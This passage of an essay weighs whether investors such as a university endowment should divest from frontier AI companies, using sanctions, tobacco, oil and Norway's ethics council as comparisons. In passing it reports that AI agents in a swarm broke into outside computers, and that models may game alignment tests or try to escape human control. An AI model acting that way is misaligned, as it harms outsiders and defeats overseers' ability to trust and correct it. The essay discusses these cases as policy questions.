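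Calculating the $2 billion, though, requires knowing how long a careful company would have spent on testing. Mining engineers know how much ventilation a mine needs, but AI researchers have no comparable standard for testing.

Repair is an even bigger problem. Kutz wanted shareholders to help compensate a company's victims, which is possible after an oil spill but not after extinction. Any payment for the risk of extinction would have to come beforehand, perhaps as money for safety research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Such a gift counts as payment for the risk only if the fund spends it on the people at risk or on making them safer.

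### Nobody can speak for everyone

South African unions could ask for economic pressure on behalf of their members, but AI puts everyone at risk, including people not yet born, and no organisation represents them all.

A letter of July 2026 is the closest thing to a call from inside the industry. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now lists 1,171. The signatories work for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI could soon outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

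Like the unions, these people know things that trustees don't, so their letter is good evidence that the risk is real. But they are building the technology, and nobody chose them to represent the people it endangers. They didn't ask investors to do anything. They complained that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and a university doesn't fix that problem by selling its shares. A comparable letter in 1985 would have come from the managers of American carmakers in South Africa, asking Washington for sanctions that applied to all of them.

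Polls might show what the public wants if pollsters also ask what people would give up for it. In South Africa in 1987, two thirds of Orkin's respondents supported sanctions, but 60% would accept no job losses. Most people would probably like AI to be safer, so it would be more useful to ask how many years they would wait for new medicines in exchange for a given reduction in risk. Someone with an incurable cancer might answer very differently from a healthy student. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

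Votes have similar limits. Towns that vote against data centres are mostly voting about their own land and electricity. An elected government can speak for its citizens on AI, but not for foreigners or future generations, who face the same danger.

Because the harm from AI is still prospective, campaigners can't claim to be answering a call from its victims. They can still object that AI companies are putting people at risk without their permission. That is a good objection to a reckless company, but it doesn't settle the whole question, because those people also haven't agreed to wait longer for medicines that AI might help develop.

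### Stigma and a product people like

Stigma grows when the public hears an accusation against a company and rejects the company's explanation. Philip Morris was easy to disbelieve because it denied what scientists had proved. The leaders of frontier AI companies, however, warn of the danger themselves, even in published essays. Campaigners therefore have no secret to expose, and many people may take the leaders' candour as a sign that they can be trusted.

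AI companies also promise far greater benefits than cigarette makers could. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Even people who doubt this may use a chatbot every day. A university would sound insincere if it sold its AI shares as a moral protest while its chemists relied on the same companies' models.

Campaigners would have a better chance against a particular practice, just as the campaign against landmines stigmatised one kind of weapon and left the rest of the arms industry alone. They might target the release of powerful models without outside testing. Users could condemn that practice without giving up AI, and a company could stop it.

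They might also reach the companies through their staff. Kemp and colleagues point out that technology companies depend on skilled employees who are hard to replace, and that Google did not renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone images, after its employees objected. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This suggests that the opinions of a few thousand researchers matter more than those of millions of users. But the July letter shows that many of those researchers are already worried and have stayed in their jobs.

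### A limit that nobody can calculate

McKibben's case against oil companies started from a known limit on emissions, but there is no known equivalent for AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

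AI's nearest substitute for a carbon budget is a threshold that a company sets for itself, such as the one METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed. An oil company that misses a carbon target can't change the carbon budget, but an AI company can change its own threshold, as Anthropic had done for automated research since its previous risk report.

The oil argument also needed investors to show that one company's plan was incompatible with the limit, and an oil company can reply that there is room for its oil if others leave theirs in the ground. Campaigners have a stronger case against a company that might build an uncontrollable AI model, because one such model could cause the harm however careful other companies are.

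The companies have had some chance to change course. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. An investor can credit them for this, but without a limit it can't judge whether they slowed enough.

### What would count as an unacceptable risk

Norway's test looks more suitable because it never required a number. The fund's criteria, as worded by the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, don't mention frontier AI, but they end with "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". The question would be whether the company is too likely to cause such a violation or contribute to one, as it is for human rights in the Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria*.

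The Council considered how serious a violation would be and how closely the company was connected to it. Extinction is as serious as a harm can be, and a company that trained the model responsible would be about as closely connected to it as possible, so the only difficulty is judging how likely extinction is.

On the October evidence, Anthropic would probably have passed, since METR's reviewers thought the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough. Models are improving quickly, so that reason will weaken every month unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic could later fail the test even if no one discovered new misalignment, if a model became capable of catastrophic harm and outside evaluators still couldn't rule out that it would try to cause it.

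An incident would strengthen the case. If a company's agents had already attacked outsiders on a small scale, and the company then trained more capable agents without fixing the cause, its conduct would resemble the repeated abuses the Council looked for in factories.

The Council on Ethics also learned that companies don't always follow their own policies. It asked for whistleblowing reports, action plans and evidence that managers had carried out those plans, and since 2021 it has given more weight to whether a company shares information that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's redactions would count against it by that standard. But a company that gives METR access and then withholds evidence from the public is still more open than one that never gives METR access, so an investor shouldn't punish the first while holding shares in the second.

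The Council applied the precautionary principle when scientists couldn't tell whether a rainforest would recover. The same reasoning could justify excluding an AI company, but the effects of clearing a forest are better understood than the effects of AI. It is also less clear what precaution requires when delay would harm people too, as it would if AI cured diseases.

### Financing Our Final Hour

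In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp and colleagues make the fullest attempt to extend divestment to catastrophes that may never happen. They searched a collection of 15,000 papers on catastrophic risk for work on business ethics or corporate governance and found one relevant paper. They also asked whether the reasons investors gave for avoiding fossil fuels and nuclear weapons applied to engineered viruses, autonomous weapons and advanced AI.

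They think the moral reasons apply to every such risk. They suggest that investors act on "plausible" risks, meaning those that fit existing scientific knowledge, rather than set a minimum probability, because nobody can calculate the probabilities reliably. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate, but much too broad for deciding what to sell. Virus research could plausibly start a pandemic, but it could also help stop one, and the plausibility test doesn't distinguish careless laboratories from careful ones.

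Two arguments for divestment appeal to investors' own interests. One is that universities and churches mean to last forever, so they shouldn't help cause a disaster that would destroy them. The other is that a large pension fund is a "universal owner", with money in almost every part of the economy, so harm done by one company reduces the fund's returns from the others.

Kemp and colleagues propose two oaths. Every institutional investor would take a Financial Hippocratic Oath, promising not to contribute to global risks. Investors heavily exposed to such risks, including universal owners and institutions meant to last forever, would go further and take a Financial Oath of Maimonides, named after the medieval physician, promising to use their investments to protect the world.

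For AI, however, they advise starting by agreeing guidelines with the companies, which is milder than the first oath seems to require. Campaigners would draw up one watchlist of companies that might develop dangerous technology and another of customers likely to misuse it. The guidelines could then commit companies to publishing worrying contracts, refusing certain customers and holding special board sessions on misuse.

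This is a reasonable way to deal with a technology that can do good and harm, but it could be too slow. Kemp and colleagues would give shareholder pressure perhaps five to ten years to work, depending on how urgent the threat is, whereas Amodei's worst fears were about the next 6 to 12 months.

### A $20 million share of a funding round

Suppose an AI company is raising $20 billion and Wexcombe considers supplying 0.1% of it, or $20 million. Suppose the chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people is 0.01% on a low estimate and 10%, the lower of Hinton's two figures, on a high one. Suppose also that this chance would fall by only a twentieth if the whole round failed, because rival companies would carry on, and that other investors would replace nine tenths of Wexcombe's money if it withheld it.

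On the high estimate, the whole round adds half a percentage point to the risk. Wexcombe's 0.1% share adds 0.0005 points, but others would replace most of its money, so its refusal would lower the risk by 0.00005 points. With 8 billion lives at stake, its refusal would prevent 4,000 expected deaths on the high estimate and four on the low estimate.

AI may also save lives. If it would save 100 million people by bringing forward new medicines, and the failure of the round would also reduce that number by a twentieth, then by the same calculation 500 fewer people would be saved because of Wexcombe's refusal.

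| | Low estimate (0.01%) | High estimate (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths that Wexcombe's refusal prevents | 4 | 4,000 |
| Expected deaths that its refusal causes by delaying medicines | 500 | 500 |
| Its 0.1% share of the deaths expected from the round | 40 | 40,000 |

If Wexcombe goes by the expected difference its investment makes, it should invest on the low estimate and refuse on the high one. The expected harm equals the expected benefit when the chance of catastrophe is 1.25%. Neither the size of Wexcombe's investment nor the number of investors waiting to replace it changes that threshold, because both change the harm and the benefit by the same proportion. They affect only how much the decision matters.

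Other assumptions do change the answer. If a failed round would mostly delay the medicines, losing only a hundredth of their benefit, the balance falls to 0.25%. If extinction is a hundred times worse than 8 billion deaths, because of all the people who would never be born, the balance falls from 1.25% to 0.0125%, barely above the low estimate. Trustees who agree about AI may therefore still disagree about the investment because they value future generations differently.

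An investor who cares about participation can ignore the replacement investors, because taking part in a wrong is still taking part even if someone else would do it instead. The last row of the table divides the round's expected deaths among investors in proportion to the money each supplied, which makes Wexcombe's share ten times its expected difference. But the participation argument depends on whether the project is wrong, not really on the size of an investor's share. It is hard to see what could justify a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and supplying only 0.1% of the money would be no excuse.

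Under the low estimate, each person is about as likely to die as an American is to die on the roads in a year. People accept that risk because most use the roads and drivers have to follow safety rules. If the low estimate is right, Wexcombe could take part in good conscience only if the company took proper precautions. So someone who cares about participation needs to know less about the exact probability, but more about how the company behaves, than someone who calculates the difference.

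The same figures show the limits of Kemp and colleagues' appeal to self-interest. On the high estimate, Wexcombe's refusal protects about $500 of its $1 billion endowment. If every investor refused and the round failed, $5 million of the endowment would be protected. A university that wants to protect itself therefore has little reason to act alone but good reason to join an agreement with other investors.

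### Leaving the field to less careful funders

The calculation assumed that AI would be safer if the funding round failed. Amodei believes the opposite about Anthropic. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can publish its safety methods, show that responsible practices are possible and push its rivals to match them. If he is right, and the risk would rise by a twentieth without the company, Wexcombe's refusal would cause 4,000 expected deaths on the high estimate instead of preventing them.

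Some evidence supports this view. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like its own employees have, the White House recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei also lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, including adding strong safeguards against biological weapons and delaying a model called Mythos. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he disclosed a training delay in November.

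According to Mowshowitz's summary, Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, objects that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it can't show that its models are safe. Amodei defends dropping the commitment as necessary for flexibility, and concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

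Nobody can observe what the world would be like without Anthropic, so an investor can't check which list matters more. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. That seems right, so showing that a company is better than its rivals is not enough to show that funding it lowers the risk.

Another frequent objection is that if Wexcombe stays away, a fund that cares nothing about safety may take its place. This matters only if Wexcombe would have behaved differently once it had invested. A large investor in a private funding round that is short of money could refuse to invest unless the company accepted outside testing, so it would give up some influence by staying out. A university that buys a few of Anthropic's public shares has no realistic chance of outvoting the founders and would do little that a less careful owner wouldn't.

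### Harms that don't need a forecast

Investors can judge some uses of AI without taking a view on whether it could cause human extinction. If a company adapts a model to help an army choose targets and the army attacks civilians, the harm is real and its victims can be identified. Norway's rules already covered weapons sales to states that seriously break the rules of war, and the Council on Ethics had dealt with surveillance technology that enabled serious abuses and with violence that grew out of online hate speech. Investors can ask the same questions about AI companies as in those cases, namely how serious the harm is and how closely the company is connected to it.

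Stigma should also work better against autonomous weapons. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that a $5 million contract to make napalm for the Vietnam War probably cost Dow Chemical billions through boycotts, reputational damage and trouble recruiting. They rate investors' leverage over autonomous weapons as high, because a few large funds own much of the big defence companies, and technology companies have given way to pressure from the public and their own staff. They also think large technology companies could easily do without contracts for such weapons. A company whose main business is frontier AI could not give up training models so easily.

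The swarm that attacked outside systems also belongs partly in this group. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but a company whose agents break into other people's computers has caused a social injury, even if a small one. Shareholders can ask what went wrong and whether the company has fixed it, and they can judge how honestly it responds. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that similar incidents with its own model were best understood as the result of "misconfiguration", a claim it later walked back.

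A trustee who excludes a company for its military work should give that as the reason. If the company gives up the military contract, it should be eligible for the fund again, even if it is training a far more powerful model than before. A trustee who would still refuse to buy the shares has a different objection, and will have to defend it with the much more uncertain evidence about catastrophe.
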